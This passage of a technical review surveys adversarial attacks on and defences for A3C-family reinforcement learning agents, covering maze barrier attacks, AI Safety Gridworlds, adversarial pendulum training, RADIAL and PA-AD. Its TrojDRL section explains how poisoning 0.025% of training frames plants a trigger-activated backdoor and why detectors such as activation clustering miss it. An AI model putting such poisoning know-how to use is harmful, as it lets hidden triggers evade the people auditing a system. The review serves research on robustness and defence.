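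| Map size | Barriers that worked | Overcome after retraining on one | Time, one example | Time, many examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 94.44% | 98.64% | 256 s | 984 s |
| 20 × 20 | 96.59% | 97.22% | 501 s | 2,832 s |
| 50 × 50 | 94.90% | 95.70% | 770 s | 7,818 s |
| 70 × 70 | 93.48% | 93.02% | 982 s | 14,687 s |
| 100 × 100 | 91.91% | 93.89% | 1,456 s | 32,259 s |

Chen and colleagues report 93.89% as the lowest level of protection, but their result for 70 × 70 maps is slightly lower. Overall, retraining on one example protected against 95.50% of the barriers, compared with 96.54% for conventional adversarial training. On the largest maps, retraining on one example took 24 minutes instead of nine hours. A third method, gradient regularization, protected against 83.67%. It penalizes a network for reacting strongly to small changes in its input. The barriers that still defeated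 the retrained agents were mostly in parts of the band already crowded with obstacles.

The same group later tried to set off a long period of retraining, before the agent found its way again, by adding a single very short barrier. In *Adversarial retraining attack of asynchronous advantage actor‐critic based pathfinding* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), barriers with an average length of 2.95 units succeeded 95% of the time.

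### Had the agents learned to navigate?

Chen and colleagues mention in a parenthesis that a robot trained with Q-learning got round the added barriers and reached its destination. They give no figures and don't say whether the Q-learning agent continued to learn on the altered map. But the result means that the barriers left a way through, which the A3C agents failed to find. It is less clear what the contrast implies about the two algorithms. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar attack by Bai and colleagues on path finding with DQN, an extension of Q-learning.

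One explanation is that the A3C agents had memorised a route. An agent that always trains on the same map can collect the full reward by learning one move for each position, without learning what to do when something blocks the way. If a new barrier stands to the right of a position where the agent has learned to move right, a greedy agent will keep trying to move right and never get any further. An agent that samples its actions will eventually move somewhere else, but its learned moves may then lead it back to the barrier. These two cases would match the two kinds of failure that Chen and colleagues counted, never arriving and arriving very late.

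Retraining with one barrier helped the agents with nearly all the others. This could mean that they learned to navigate, but a simpler possibility is that each agent learned one detour. All the barriers for a map cross the same band, so a detour outside the band would avoid most of them. Chen and colleagues tested the retrained agents only on barriers computed from the original agent's value estimate. A stricter test would compute a new band for each retrained agent and block that one.

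Other studies show that agents need to train on many layouts before they can handle new ones. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on a single level of a Zelda-like game scored close to the maximum on that level but often did worse on new levels than an agent that acted at random.

A3C itself can do better when its training environments are varied enough. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) found that A3C agents could generalize perfectly to new grid worlds after training on 10,000 others. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that PPO agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents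 that saw only the 9 × 9 cells around them did noticeably worse in new mazes than in familiar ones, even after training on 20,000 mazes.

Chen and colleagues trained each agent on a single map, so memorisation is the most likely explanation. Testing the agents on new maps without added barriers would help settle the question. If they failed there too, the barrier attack's success would mainly reflect a lack of variety in their training, and an attacker would hardly need the gradient band to exploit that weakness.

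### Moved lava

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested this kind of failure directly by running two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow (an extended version of DQN), on a set of small grid worlds built at DeepMind. In four of the tasks, which the paper calls robustness problems, the reward exactly matches what the designers want, but something makes it hard to earn.

One of these tasks has a lake of lava with a bridge across it. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The bridge was always in the same place during training, but was one cell higher or lower in the test.

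A2C agents averaged −78.5 points in the test and Rainbow agents −72.5. An agent that touched neither the lava nor the goal for 100 steps would score −100. Some agents went straight into the lava, while others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. Leike and colleagues trained each algorithm 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, partly because A2C was unstable. A few failed runs therefore probably don't explain the low scores.

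Missing information doesn't explain them either. Chen and colleagues' robot could sense only its immediate surroundings, but these agents received the contents of every cell, including the lava. Because the lava never moved during training, an agent could learn a safe route without learning to use that information.

The lava test is deliberately hard, and Leike and colleagues point out that training on many versions of the lava world would have made it much easier. In its announcement, DeepMind (2017) called the results "unsurprising", since nobody had designed these agents to solve such problems. The test shows what to expect from A2C without special measures, not what it could learn from more varied training.

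Leike and colleagues suggest two ways to cope with moved lava, but they tested neither. An agent could learn to detect the lava and react to it, or it could choose the route that stays furthest from the lava it knows about. Researchers still test agents in these grid worlds. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses them to test safety shields, which replace an agent's unsafe actions with safer ones. The agents use Dyna-Q, an algorithm that learns from both real and simulated experience.

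### A friend, a foe and an island

A2C did much better in a task with an opponent. The agent chooses between two boxes, only one of which contains a reward. In one room, a "friend" predicts the agent's choice from its past choices and puts the reward in that box. In another room, a "foe" puts the reward in the box that the agent seems least likely to choose. In a third room, the reward is placed at random.

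An agent that always chooses the same box does well with the friend but gets nothing from the foe. Against the foe, the best strategy is to choose each box half the time, which makes the agent's next choice unpredictable. A2C learned suitable probabilities and came close to the best possible result in all three rooms.

Rainbow had more trouble with the foe because it acts greedily, like DQN, apart from occasional random moves. It learned to push against a wall until one of those random moves took it to a box. This worked at first but became a poor strategy as the share of random moves fell to 1%.

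The result suggests that a stochastic policy can help against an opponent who tries to predict the agent's actions. It doesn't show that A2C can handle an unfamiliar opponent, because Leike and colleagues trained a separate agent in each room. And an attacker who perturbs the agent's observations doesn't need to predict its next action in this way.

In a third task, a robot has to cross an island without touching the water, even while it is still learning. At each step it also receives its distance from the water. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning, because neither can use the distance as a constraint.

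The fourth task doesn't apply to A2C. In it, the agent can drink a flask of whisky that raises its rate of random exploratory moves to 90%, but A2C explores by sampling from its policy and has no such rate.

### An opponent that pushes a pendulum

Another way to prepare an agent for a changed environment is to make training harder. In *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Jia and Choset (2019) trained A3C agents to swing a pendulum up and balance it while a second agent, the adversary, tried to make them fail. They called this method AR-A3C.

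The pendulum is a 50-centimetre aluminium rod that weighs 271 grams. The motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth at least three times to build up enough energy. At each step the reward is

$$r = -(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\dot\theta^2 + 0.001\,a^2),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from upright, $\dot\theta$ is the speed of rotation and $a$ is the agent's action. A pendulum that stands still and upright earns 0, the highest possible reward. One that hangs straight down earns about −9.9.

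The adversary receives the opposite reward, $-r$, so it gains whatever the first agent loses. If $\mu$ is the policy of the first agent and $\nu$ that of the adversary, training aims at

$$\max_\mu \min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

The first agent looks for the policy that does best against the most harmful adversary. Each A3C worker runs both agents at once, and each agent has its own actor and critic. At every step both agents apply a force to the pendulum, and after each batch of steps both update their networks. An earlier method that used TRPO trained the two agents in turn. Gu and colleagues say that updating both from the same batch can halve the number of episodes.

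The adversary's force must be limited so that the first agent can still learn the task, but an adversary that is too weak makes no difference. Gu and colleagues adjusted the limit until the agent got enough practice against disturbances but could still perform as well as an agent trained without an adversary.

The adversary learned to push against the agent. It also learned to push in the same direction as the agent at times, so that the pendulum went past the top and fell on the other side.

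For the real pendulum, Gu and colleagues mounted two motors on the same axis, one for each agent. When they trained ordinary A3C for comparison, they left the second motor attached but switched off, so both versions had to overcome the same friction. They trained the policies for 1,500 episodes in simulation and then for about 300 more on the hardware.

They tested the trained agents in three ways:

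- In simulation, they applied an adversary's force to both kinds of agent. The reward of the ordinary A3C agent dropped sharply even when the force was small, while the AR-A3C agent's changed little.
- On the real pendulum, they attached weights of 20, 40, 60 and 80 grams to the end of the rod. The ordinary agent soon failed as the weight increased, while the AR-A3C agent earned much higher rewards on average.
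- They also used the second motor to knock the real pendulum off balance. The AR-A3C agent recovered quickly, while the ordinary agent spun the pendulum for a long time before balancing it again.

The test with added weights is the most convincing, because the AR-A3C agent had trained against pushes but not with a heavier pendulum. The change was also large. If the rod turns about one end, adding 80 grams at the other end raises its moment of inertia (how hard it is to start or stop the rotation) by almost 90%. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier argument that changes in mass or friction act like additional forces, which may explain why training against pushes helped.

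The evidence is still limited. Gu and colleagues present most of their results as graphs and don't report how much they varied between training runs. They claim in the abstract that AR-A3C also does better without disturbances, but the two agents performed about equally well on the real pendulum when it had no added weight. A pendulum with one joint is also much simpler than a walking robot, and its agent receives three physical measurements instead of an image. The experiment shows that training against an adversary can make an A3C agent more tolerant of physical changes, but not how well the method works on harder tasks.

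### A trigger hidden during training

No one tampered with the training of the agents discussed so far in this section, though the conditions were sometimes hard. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker who interferes with training to plant a backdoor that responds to a pattern on the screen, called the trigger.

In the conference version of the paper, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues call this the first backdoor attack on A3C. But they ran their experiments with publicly available code from Clemente and colleagues, whose algorithm is synchronous, like A2C. The attack doesn't obviously depend on this difference, but the experiments don't show whether asynchronous updates would make it easier or harder.

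The trigger was a small grey square in the top left corner of the image, where it didn't interfere with the game. The attacker added the square to a small share of the training frames and changed the rewards at those moments, so that the agent learned to associate the square with the behaviour the attacker wanted.

Kiourti and colleagues considered two kinds of attacker, and both succeeded. One controls only the environment, for example by tampering with a simulator, and can change only observations and rewards. The other runs the training, as a cloud provider does, and can also override the agent's actions.

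In a targeted attack, the trigger makes the agent choose one particular action. Altering 20,000 of 80 million training frames, or 0.025%, was enough to make the agents choose that action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was visible. In an untargeted attack, the trigger makes the agent act almost at random. This required altering between 80,000 and 320,000 frames, depending on the game.

Kiourti and colleagues measured the damage by showing the trigger continuously from a random point in the game and counting the steps until the agent lost a life. They ran the same test on normally trained agents to check that the trigger alone wasn't what harmed play. The targeted results in the table are for the attacker who runs the training.

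| Game | Normal agent | Targeted backdoor | Untargeted backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 822 | 24 | 32 |
| Qbert | 570 | 34 | 68 |
| Seaquest | 274 | 33 | 124 |
| Space Invaders | 221 | 75 | 102 |
| Crazy Climber | 664 | 423 | 446 |

In Breakout, 24 steps is roughly the time between two hits of the ball, so the agent usually missed the ball the next time. In Crazy Climber, the agents with a backdoor survived much longer, but they stopped making progress and gained no points before losing a life, while the normal agent gained 13,870 on average.

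Without the trigger, the agents played about as well as normal ones, so an ordinary performance test would not reveal the backdoor. Kiourti and colleagues therefore tried defences designed for image classifiers.

Neural Cleanse had some success. It needs only the trained network, not the training data, and searches for patterns that push the network towards a particular output. On the Breakout agent with a targeted backdoor, it found a pattern close to the real trigger, which a person would probably recognize as suspicious. It failed on the untargeted backdoor because that trigger doesn't favour any single action. It produced a different false trigger for each of the game's four actions.

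Activation clustering failed even on the targeted backdoor. This method groups training examples by the network's internal activity, in the hope that the altered ones will form their own group. Only 0.025% of the frames were altered, which was too few to form one. Even when Kiourti and colleagues raised the share of altered frames in the sample to 10%, the method grouped them with clean ones. It separated them only when it was set to find three groups instead of two, and a defender wouldn't know to choose that number. The agent also seemed to choose the target action for two different reasons in normal play, whereas the method assumes there is only one.

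A third method, spectral signatures, looks for statistical outliers in the training data, removes them and retrains the network. Kiourti and colleagues explain that it is hard to apply to agents. A defender who hired someone else to train the agent may not have the training data. Even a defender who has it can't simply retrain the agent on the remaining frames, because the frames aren't labelled with correct actions, and returning to the environment could expose the agent to more tampering.

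Researchers have since developed defences specifically for reinforcement learning, but attacks have also improved. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports success rates near 100% in 12 Atari environments, without affecting normal play. An attacker may not need to interfere with training. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors without access to the training data, and one of their attacks evaded two leading defences for reinforcement learning agents.

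## Can A3C agents be trained to resist attack?

A3C agents can learn to withstand small changes to the image. The most convincing results come from RADIAL, a training method that uses limits on what any perturbation could do instead of examples of attacks. In the game RoadRunner, an A3C agent trained this way kept about 90% of the return it earned without an attack, while an undefended agent lost nearly all of its return under the same attack. The evidence for A3C covers only three Atari games and only altered observations, whereas the extra training in mazes and on the pendulum prepared agents for a changed environment.

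### Retraining on altered frames

The simplest defence is to train the agent under attack. Kos and Song took an A3C agent that already played Pong well and continued its training while altering every frame with either random noise ($\beta$ = 0.05 or 0.1) or FGSM ($\varepsilon$ = 0.001 or 0.005). Once the agent played well again, they froze its weights and attacked it with FGSM at $\varepsilon$ = 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01.

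The agent became resistant to some levels of FGSM when it was retrained with enough noise or large enough perturbations. The resistance carried over to perturbations larger and smaller than those used in retraining. Retraining with FGSM seemed to protect the agent better than retraining with noise, but Kos and Song call these results preliminary and show them only as graphs. Noise had barely protected the digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues. It may have worked better in Pong because the noise there could be five to 100 times as large as the perturbations in the tests.

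The tests used the same one-step attack that the agents had met in training, so they can't show whether a more thorough attack would also fail. Kos and Song's maps of the agent's actions around a single frame suggest that such an attack might succeed. A stable policy would be expected to choose the same action throughout a large area around the original frame, but the map was still fragmented after both kinds of retraining, and seemed even more so than before. Harmful frames therefore still existed close to the original, and a search with many small steps might find some that a single FGSM step misses. Kos and Song accept that slower, optimization-based attacks may still work.

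The maps are a reason for caution, but they don't prove that the defence failed. They show only one frame and two of the 1,764 directions in which it can change, and a different action doesn't always lose the agent a point.

Similar training failed for other algorithms. Zhang and colleagues trained a DQN agent to play Pong while attacking half of its frames. The agent scored only 10.1 without an attack, and a ten-step PGD attack with $\varepsilon$ = 1/255 still made it lose every point. A PPO agent trained in Hopper with half of its steps under attack earned 174 without an attack, while a normally trained agent earned 3,168. Zhang and colleagues point out that Kos and Song used a weak attack on one of the simplest Atari games.

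### Bounding every perturbation at once

Training on adversarial examples protects an agent only against perturbations like those the attack finds. Interval bound propagation instead computes bounds on each network output that hold for every perturbation within the limit $\varepsilon$.

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and computes two action scores:

$$z_1 = 2x - y, \qquad z_2 = x + y.$$

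At $x = 0.5$ and $y = 0.2$ the scores are 0.8 and 0.7, so a greedy agent takes the first action. If the attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, $x$ can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and $y$ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The first score is lowest when $x = 0.4$ and $y = 0.3$, which gives $2 \times 0.4 - 0.3 = 0.5$. The other limits follow in the same way.

| ε | Range of first score | Range of second score | Can the choice change? |
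|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | Perhaps, because the ranges overlap |
| 0.01 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.68 to 0.72 | No |

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker can change the choice. With $x = 0.4$ and $y = 0.3$, the scores are 0.5 and 0.7.

In a larger network, the calculation goes through one layer at a time. If input $i$ to a layer can vary by $r_i$ in either direction, a weighted sum with weights $w_i$ can vary by $\sum_i |w_i| r_i$ in either direction. For the first layer, this is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, the same quantity as in the derivation of FGSM. Between layers, the network replaces negative numbers with zero. This step never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the ends of the new range.

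An overlap doesn't prove that an attack exists, because each range assumes the worst inputs for its own score. In the example, the first score leads by $x - 2y = 0.1$, and an attacker can reduce this lead by at most $3\varepsilon$. The choice can therefore change only if $\varepsilon$ is above 0.033, but the ranges already meet at $\varepsilon = 0.02$. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so the ranges for a normally trained network can be too wide to be useful. Training the network on the ranges makes them narrower.

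### The RADIAL loss

Oikarinen and colleagues built RADIAL (short for "robust adversarial loss") on these ranges. It combines the normal loss of A3C with an adversarial loss:

$$L = \kappa L_{\text{nom}} + (1 - \kappa) L_{\text{adv}}.$$

For A3C they set $\kappa$ to 0.9, or 0.8 in RoadRunner. If $a$ is the action the agent took and $y$ stands for each of the other actions, the adversarial loss is

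$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y \max\big(0,\, \pi(a \mid s) - \pi(y \mid s)\big)\, \max\big(0,\, \overline{z}_y - \underline{z}_a + \eta_y\big)\Big].$$

The second factor measures the overlap by comparing the highest possible score of the other action, $\overline{z}_y$, with the lowest possible score of the action taken, $\underline{z}_a$. The margin $\eta_y$ is half of $a$'s lead on the unaltered frame, or 0 if it has none. In the example, the lead is 0.1 and the margin is 0.05. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the second factor is $0.9 - 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.45$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is $0.72 - 0.77 + 0.05 = 0$, so training does not change the network.

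The first factor weights the overlap by the difference between the two actions' probabilities. Scores of 0.8 and 0.7 correspond to probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475, so the overlap of 0.45 has a weight of only 0.05. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the same overlap would count 16 times as much. The reasoning is that swapping two equally good actions does no harm. However, Grushin and colleagues found that A3C's probabilities are a poor guide to how much a choice matters. The DQN version of RADIAL instead uses differences in action values, which measure the stakes more directly.

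The weight is also zero whenever the agent samples an action that is no more likely than the alternative. Oikarinen and colleagues tried a symmetric loss to fix the equivalent problem in DQN, but it brought no clear improvement.

RADIAL bounds only the policy's outputs. It computes the value estimate, the advantage and the entropy bonus from the unaltered frame, because a trained agent doesn't need them to choose an action. So an attacker may still be able to distort the value estimate, which would matter if, for example, a monitoring program relied on it.

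Oikarinen and colleagues also tested a loss that looks more principled, a strict upper bound on A3C's own loss under attack. The bound assumes the lowest possible probability for an action with a positive advantage and the highest possible for one with a negative advantage. It did worse than the overlap loss in every game they tested. In BankHeist, for example, the A3C agent's nominal return was 760 with this loss and 1,037 with the overlap loss.

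Each A3C agent trained normally for 20 million steps and then with RADIAL for another 10 million. During the first two thirds of the RADIAL phase, $\varepsilon$ rose gradually from 0 to 1/255, or one brightness step. A training run took about four hours with 16 workers and four graphics processors.

### Penalizing changes in the policy

The main earlier method is the state-adversarial or SA regularizer of Zhang and colleagues, which penalizes an agent if a permitted perturbation could change its policy. They justify it with a theorem about the total variation distance $D_{TV}$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If an attack changes an agent's probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1. The theorem limits how much value the most harmful adversary $\nu^*$ can take away:

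$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - V_{\pi,\nu^*}(s)\big] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big).$$

Here $B(s)$ contains the observations that the adversary may substitute for $s$, and

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |r|.$$

An agent whose action probabilities hardly change therefore can't lose much, but the constant $\alpha$ is very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802, while two values can never differ by more than 200. The bound is useful only if the distance stays below about 0.01 in every state, so the theorem gives a reason for the penalty rather than a practical guarantee.

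For DQN, the penalty applies unless the preferred action leads all others by a fixed margin under every permitted perturbation. Oikarinen and colleagues criticize the fixed margin because a network may have to exaggerate small differences in value to reach it. In one episode of Freeway, they found that the SA version of DQN consistently overestimated its action values. RADIAL instead uses a margin that grows with the difference in value between the actions.

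Zhang and colleagues tested their regularizer on PPO, DDPG and DQN, but not on A3C. They also showed theoretically that a stochastic policy, which is the kind A3C learns, can do better under attack than any deterministic one. In their example, an agent moves among three states and the adversary can make any state look like any other. The best normal policy has a value of 100 without the adversary and 0 with it. An agent that chooses by coin flip gets 50 in both cases because it ignores what it sees. Oikarinen and colleagues made their agents act greedily in the tests, so their results don't show whether sampling actions would have helped.

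### Results in three Atari games

The table compares the two versions of RADIAL with SA-DQN, the DQN agent trained with the SA regularizer. Oikarinen and colleagues used the same PGD attacks as in their tests of undefended A3C agents. All three agents had trained with $\varepsilon$ = 1/255.

| Game | ε in brightness steps | RADIAL-A3C | RADIAL-DQN | SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0 | 1,037 | 1,350 | 1,238 |
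| BankHeist | 1 | 975 | 1,350 | 1,237 |
| BankHeist | 3 | 949 | 1,348 | 1,213 |
| BankHeist | 5 | 712 | 1,183 | 1,130 |
| Pong | 0, 1 and 3 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong | 5 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 |
| RoadRunner | 0 | 34,825 | 44,495 | 45,870 |
| RoadRunner | 1 | 31,960 | 44,445 | 44,300 |
| RoadRunner | 3 | 29,920 | 39,560 | 20,170 |
| RoadRunner | 5 | 31,545 | 23,820 | 3,350 |

RADIAL-A3C scored lower than RADIAL-DQN at every perturbation size in BankHeist and matched it in Pong. In RoadRunner, it scored lower at perturbations of up to three brightness steps but clearly higher at five. Its own RoadRunner score was slightly higher at five steps than at three, but that difference is within the margin of error.

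The study has no A3C results for its fourth game, Freeway, because A3C didn't learn to play it. Freeway was also one of A3C's worst games in 2016. RADIAL-DQN scored 33.2 in Freeway without an attack and 29.1 at five steps.

RADIAL helped A3C most against perturbations larger than any for which it had computed bounds during training. At five steps, the undefended A3C agents failed in all three games. At one step, the size used in training, they hardly needed a defence, and in BankHeist the undefended agent scored 1,103 against the RADIAL agent's 975.

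### Is the greedy worst case a true worst case?

A PGD test shows only what one attack achieved. Finding the lowest return that any attack could cause is impractical, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the game. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore proposed the greedy worst-case reward, which needs only one run through the game. At each step, the procedure is:

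1. Compute the range of each action's probability under all permitted perturbations.
2. Rule out every action whose highest possible probability is below the lowest possible probability of some other action.
3. Make the agent take the remaining action that is least likely on the unaltered frame, and add the reward to the total.

In the example with two scores, the agent would take the second action at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the first at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

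The result only estimates the true worst case. It may be too low, because the ranges are too wide and include actions that no perturbation can cause, or too high, because the least likely action isn't always the one that does the most harm over the rest of the game.

The greedy worst-case reward can be hard to interpret. For the undefended A3C agent in Pong, it was −21 at one brightness step, although the agent still scored 21 under PGD. Either the ranges were too wide or PGD missed a successful attack, and we can't tell which from these two numbers alone. For RADIAL-A3C, the greedy and PGD results were closer, at 21 and 21 in Pong, 852 and 975 in BankHeist, and 31,885 and 31,960 in RoadRunner.

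Oikarinen and colleagues checked the greedy measure against an exhaustive search of every action sequence that the ranges allowed. The search was feasible only for the opening of a Freeway game, where they tested whether the agent would score its first point within 80 steps. The two methods agreed in every episode at three of five perturbation sizes. At the other two sizes, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy measure was too optimistic in the other three. The test used a DQN agent, so the measure's accuracy for A3C is less certain. Even the exhaustive search gives a reliable lower limit only if both the policy and the game are deterministic.

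A simpler measure is the share of steps at which no permitted perturbation can change the action. With perturbations limited to one brightness step, this share was 72% for RADIAL-A3C in BankHeist, 76% in Pong and 92% in RoadRunner. A high share doesn't guarantee a high return, since one changed action early in a game can lead to a very different game.

Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common term "certified defense" for RADIAL because such methods provide no certificates for data they haven't seen. Zhang and colleagues similarly write that an agent's reward can't be certified in most tasks. Pong was an exception for their SA-DQN agent, because the bounds ruled out a change of action in every frame of the Pong games they tested. No attack within the perturbation limit could have lowered the agent's score in those games.

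### Tests with a stronger attack

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) tested RADIAL with PA-AD, an attack that has two parts, a director and an actor. The director uses reinforcement learning to learn which action at each step would lose the victim the most reward. The actor then computes a perturbation to cause that action, using 30 steps of PGD in this test.

The test used the agents that Oikarinen and colleagues had published, with $\varepsilon$ at three brightness steps. In RoadRunner, RADIAL-A3C scored 29,768 under attack, compared with 30,854 without it. In BankHeist, its return fell from 847 to 620, or 73% of the original. The attack also exposed weaknesses that earlier tests had missed. RADIAL-DQN, which had scored 39,560 in RoadRunner under the original PGD attack, scored 1,366 under this one.

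These agents were easier to defend than most Atari agents because they received one frame at a time instead of four, which gives an attacker fewer inputs to change. In the same paper, FGSM with $\varepsilon$ = 0.002, about half a brightness step, reduced an undefended four-frame A2C agent's RoadRunner score from 34,367 to 9,198. The success of RADIAL-A3C therefore doesn't show that the method would protect the four-frame A3C agents that researchers attacked in 2017.

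The paper also compared four defences for A2C in the usual four-frame setting, though only in BankHeist. Two agents underwent adversarial training, one against FGSM and the other against an attack that changes the action probabilities as much as possible. A third used the SA regularizer, and the fourth used PA-ATLA, which alternates between training the agent and training a PA-AD attacker.

| A2C agent in BankHeist | No attack | PA-AD, 1 step | PA-AD, 3 steps |
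|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1,228 | 436 | 284 |
| Adversarial training, FGSM | 948 | 704 | 521 |
| Adversarial training, largest policy change | 743 | 529 | 403 |
| SA regularizer | 1,029 | 836 | 644 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,076 | 862 | 757 |

Every defence lowered the nominal return and raised the return under attack. Adversarial training with FGSM was more useful here than in the DQN and PPO experiments of Zhang and colleagues, but it lowered the nominal return by almost a quarter. PA-ATLA had the best results under attack, although its lead over the SA regularizer at one step was small compared with the variation between episodes. PA-ATLA agents also had the advantage of being trained against the attack used in the test. With PPO agents, the paper found that each defence worked best against the kind of attacker used in its training.

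The choice of attack mattered as much as the choice of defence. At one brightness step, FGSM left the undefended A2C agent with 972 points, while PA-AD left it with 436. A researcher who used only FGSM would have concluded that the agent was fairly robust.

### Cleaning the image, and defences since 2022

A defender can also leave the agent unchanged and clean up its observations. In Pong, He and colleagues tested two such methods on an A3C agent. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, while MimicDiffusion uses a generative model to reconstruct the frame. The table includes their own attack, AAT, which takes earlier perturbations into account when planning each new one.

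| A3C agent in Pong | Median filter | MimicDiffusion |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 19.1 | 20.2 |
| FGSM | 18.3 | 19.0 |
| PA-AD | 10.2 | 14.4 |
| AAT | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Both methods almost completely stopped FGSM, which had driven the unprotected agent's score down to −20.4. Against AAT, the agent still won on average, but only narrowly. An attacker who knows about the filter could also account for it when computing the perturbation. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a study in which stronger attacks broke 13 published defences for image classifiers, so success against existing attacks is weak evidence that a filter will stop new ones.

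Newer training methods are rarely tested on A3C. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) describes a method that prepares agents for the worst case without training an attacker. Its main tests use PPO and DQN, with A2C only in an appendix. In 2025, Mohan and colleagues protected a DQN driving agent whose observations are 25 numbers rather than an image. They passed each observation through three separate defences and averaged the results. They tested this only against FGSM. *RoAd-RL* reports results for DQN, PPO and SAC.

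Apart from the small A3C comparison by Andam and colleagues, the best evidence on robust training for A3C still comes from RADIAL and the 2021 PA-AD test. The software library that Andam and colleagues released in 2026 includes PA-AD and several other strong attacks, but its only standard training algorithm is PPO, so testing RADIAL-A3C with it would first require adding A3C.

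## Is A3C more robust than DQN?

In most comparisons, agents trained with A3C or its synchronous version, A2C, kept more of their return under attack than DQN agents did. The training algorithm may not be the reason, because the agents also differed in how they chose actions, how well they played and how long they trained. Researchers have controlled for only one or two of these differences at a time.

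### Where the ranking comes from

Huang and colleagues found that DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C and TRPO agents, especially to $\ell_\infty$ attacks in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Lin and colleagues also found DQN more vulnerable in most of their games, but Pong was the exception.

The two studies therefore contradict each other on Pong, and they differed in too many ways to say why. Huang's team used FGSM on every frame, while Lin's team used a many-step attack at chosen moments. Lin's team also gave each algorithm the network from its original paper, so their A3C and DQN agents differed in more than the training algorithm.

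TRPO agents were also more robust than DQN agents, even though TRPO doesn't use A3C's asynchronous updates. Asynchrony is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for A3C's advantage.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* provides further evidence, although it was designed to compare attacks rather than algorithms. It reports scores for DQN and A2C agents in five of the same games, averaging each score over 1,000 episodes. PA-AD is the paper's own learned attack.

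| Game | Agent | ε | No attack | FGSM | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −21 |
| Pong | A2C | 0.0005 | 20 | −4 | −13 |
| Alien | DQN | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 256 |
| Alien | A2C | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,062 | 507 |
| Tutankham | DQN | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 0 |
| Tutankham | A2C | 0.001 | 258 | 139 | 71 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | A2C | 0.002 | 34,367 | 9,198 | 2,773 |
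| Seaquest | DQN | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,304 |
| Seaquest | A2C | 0.005 | 1,752 | 356 | 4 |

The A2C agents faced larger perturbations in every game, so the comparison with DQN is informative only where A2C still did better. It did so under both attacks in Pong, Alien and Tutankham, and under PA-AD in RoadRunner. In Alien, the two agents performed almost equally well without an attack, but A2C kept 66% of its return under FGSM while DQN kept 50%. The Seaquest result is inconclusive because the A2C agent lost more but faced a perturbation ten times as large.

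Any ranking of A3C and DQN by robustness applies only to small perturbations, since at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the attacks in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* could wipe out the returns of three kinds of agent. It also applies only to undefended agents, because DQN matched or beat A3C in most tests after RADIAL training.

### Forcing wrong actions on a balancing agent

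An agent can lose return under attack because a perturbation easily changes its actions, or because it recovers badly from a wrong action. *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) measured only recovery from wrong actions. Its attacker could replace the victim's action with a worse one, and every attempt succeeded, so the experiment used no perturbed images and no limit $\varepsilon$ on perturbation size.

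The task was CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent receives four numbers: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and the speed of the pole's tip. It earns one point per step, up to 500, and the episode ends early if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart goes too far to one side.

Behzadan and Hsu attacked agents trained with DQN, A2C and PPO2, an implementation of PPO. For each victim they trained an attacker, itself a DQN agent, that decided at every step whether to intervene. The attacker lost one point for each intervention and received 500 minus the victim's score at the end of the episode. They measured the damage as regret, the victim's normal return minus its return under attack.

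| Victim | Training steps | Interventions, no limit | Regret, no limit | Regret, five interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 100,000 | 6.95 | 491.15 | 462.5 |
| PPO2 | 1,000,000 | 7.72 | 490.47 | 268.2 |
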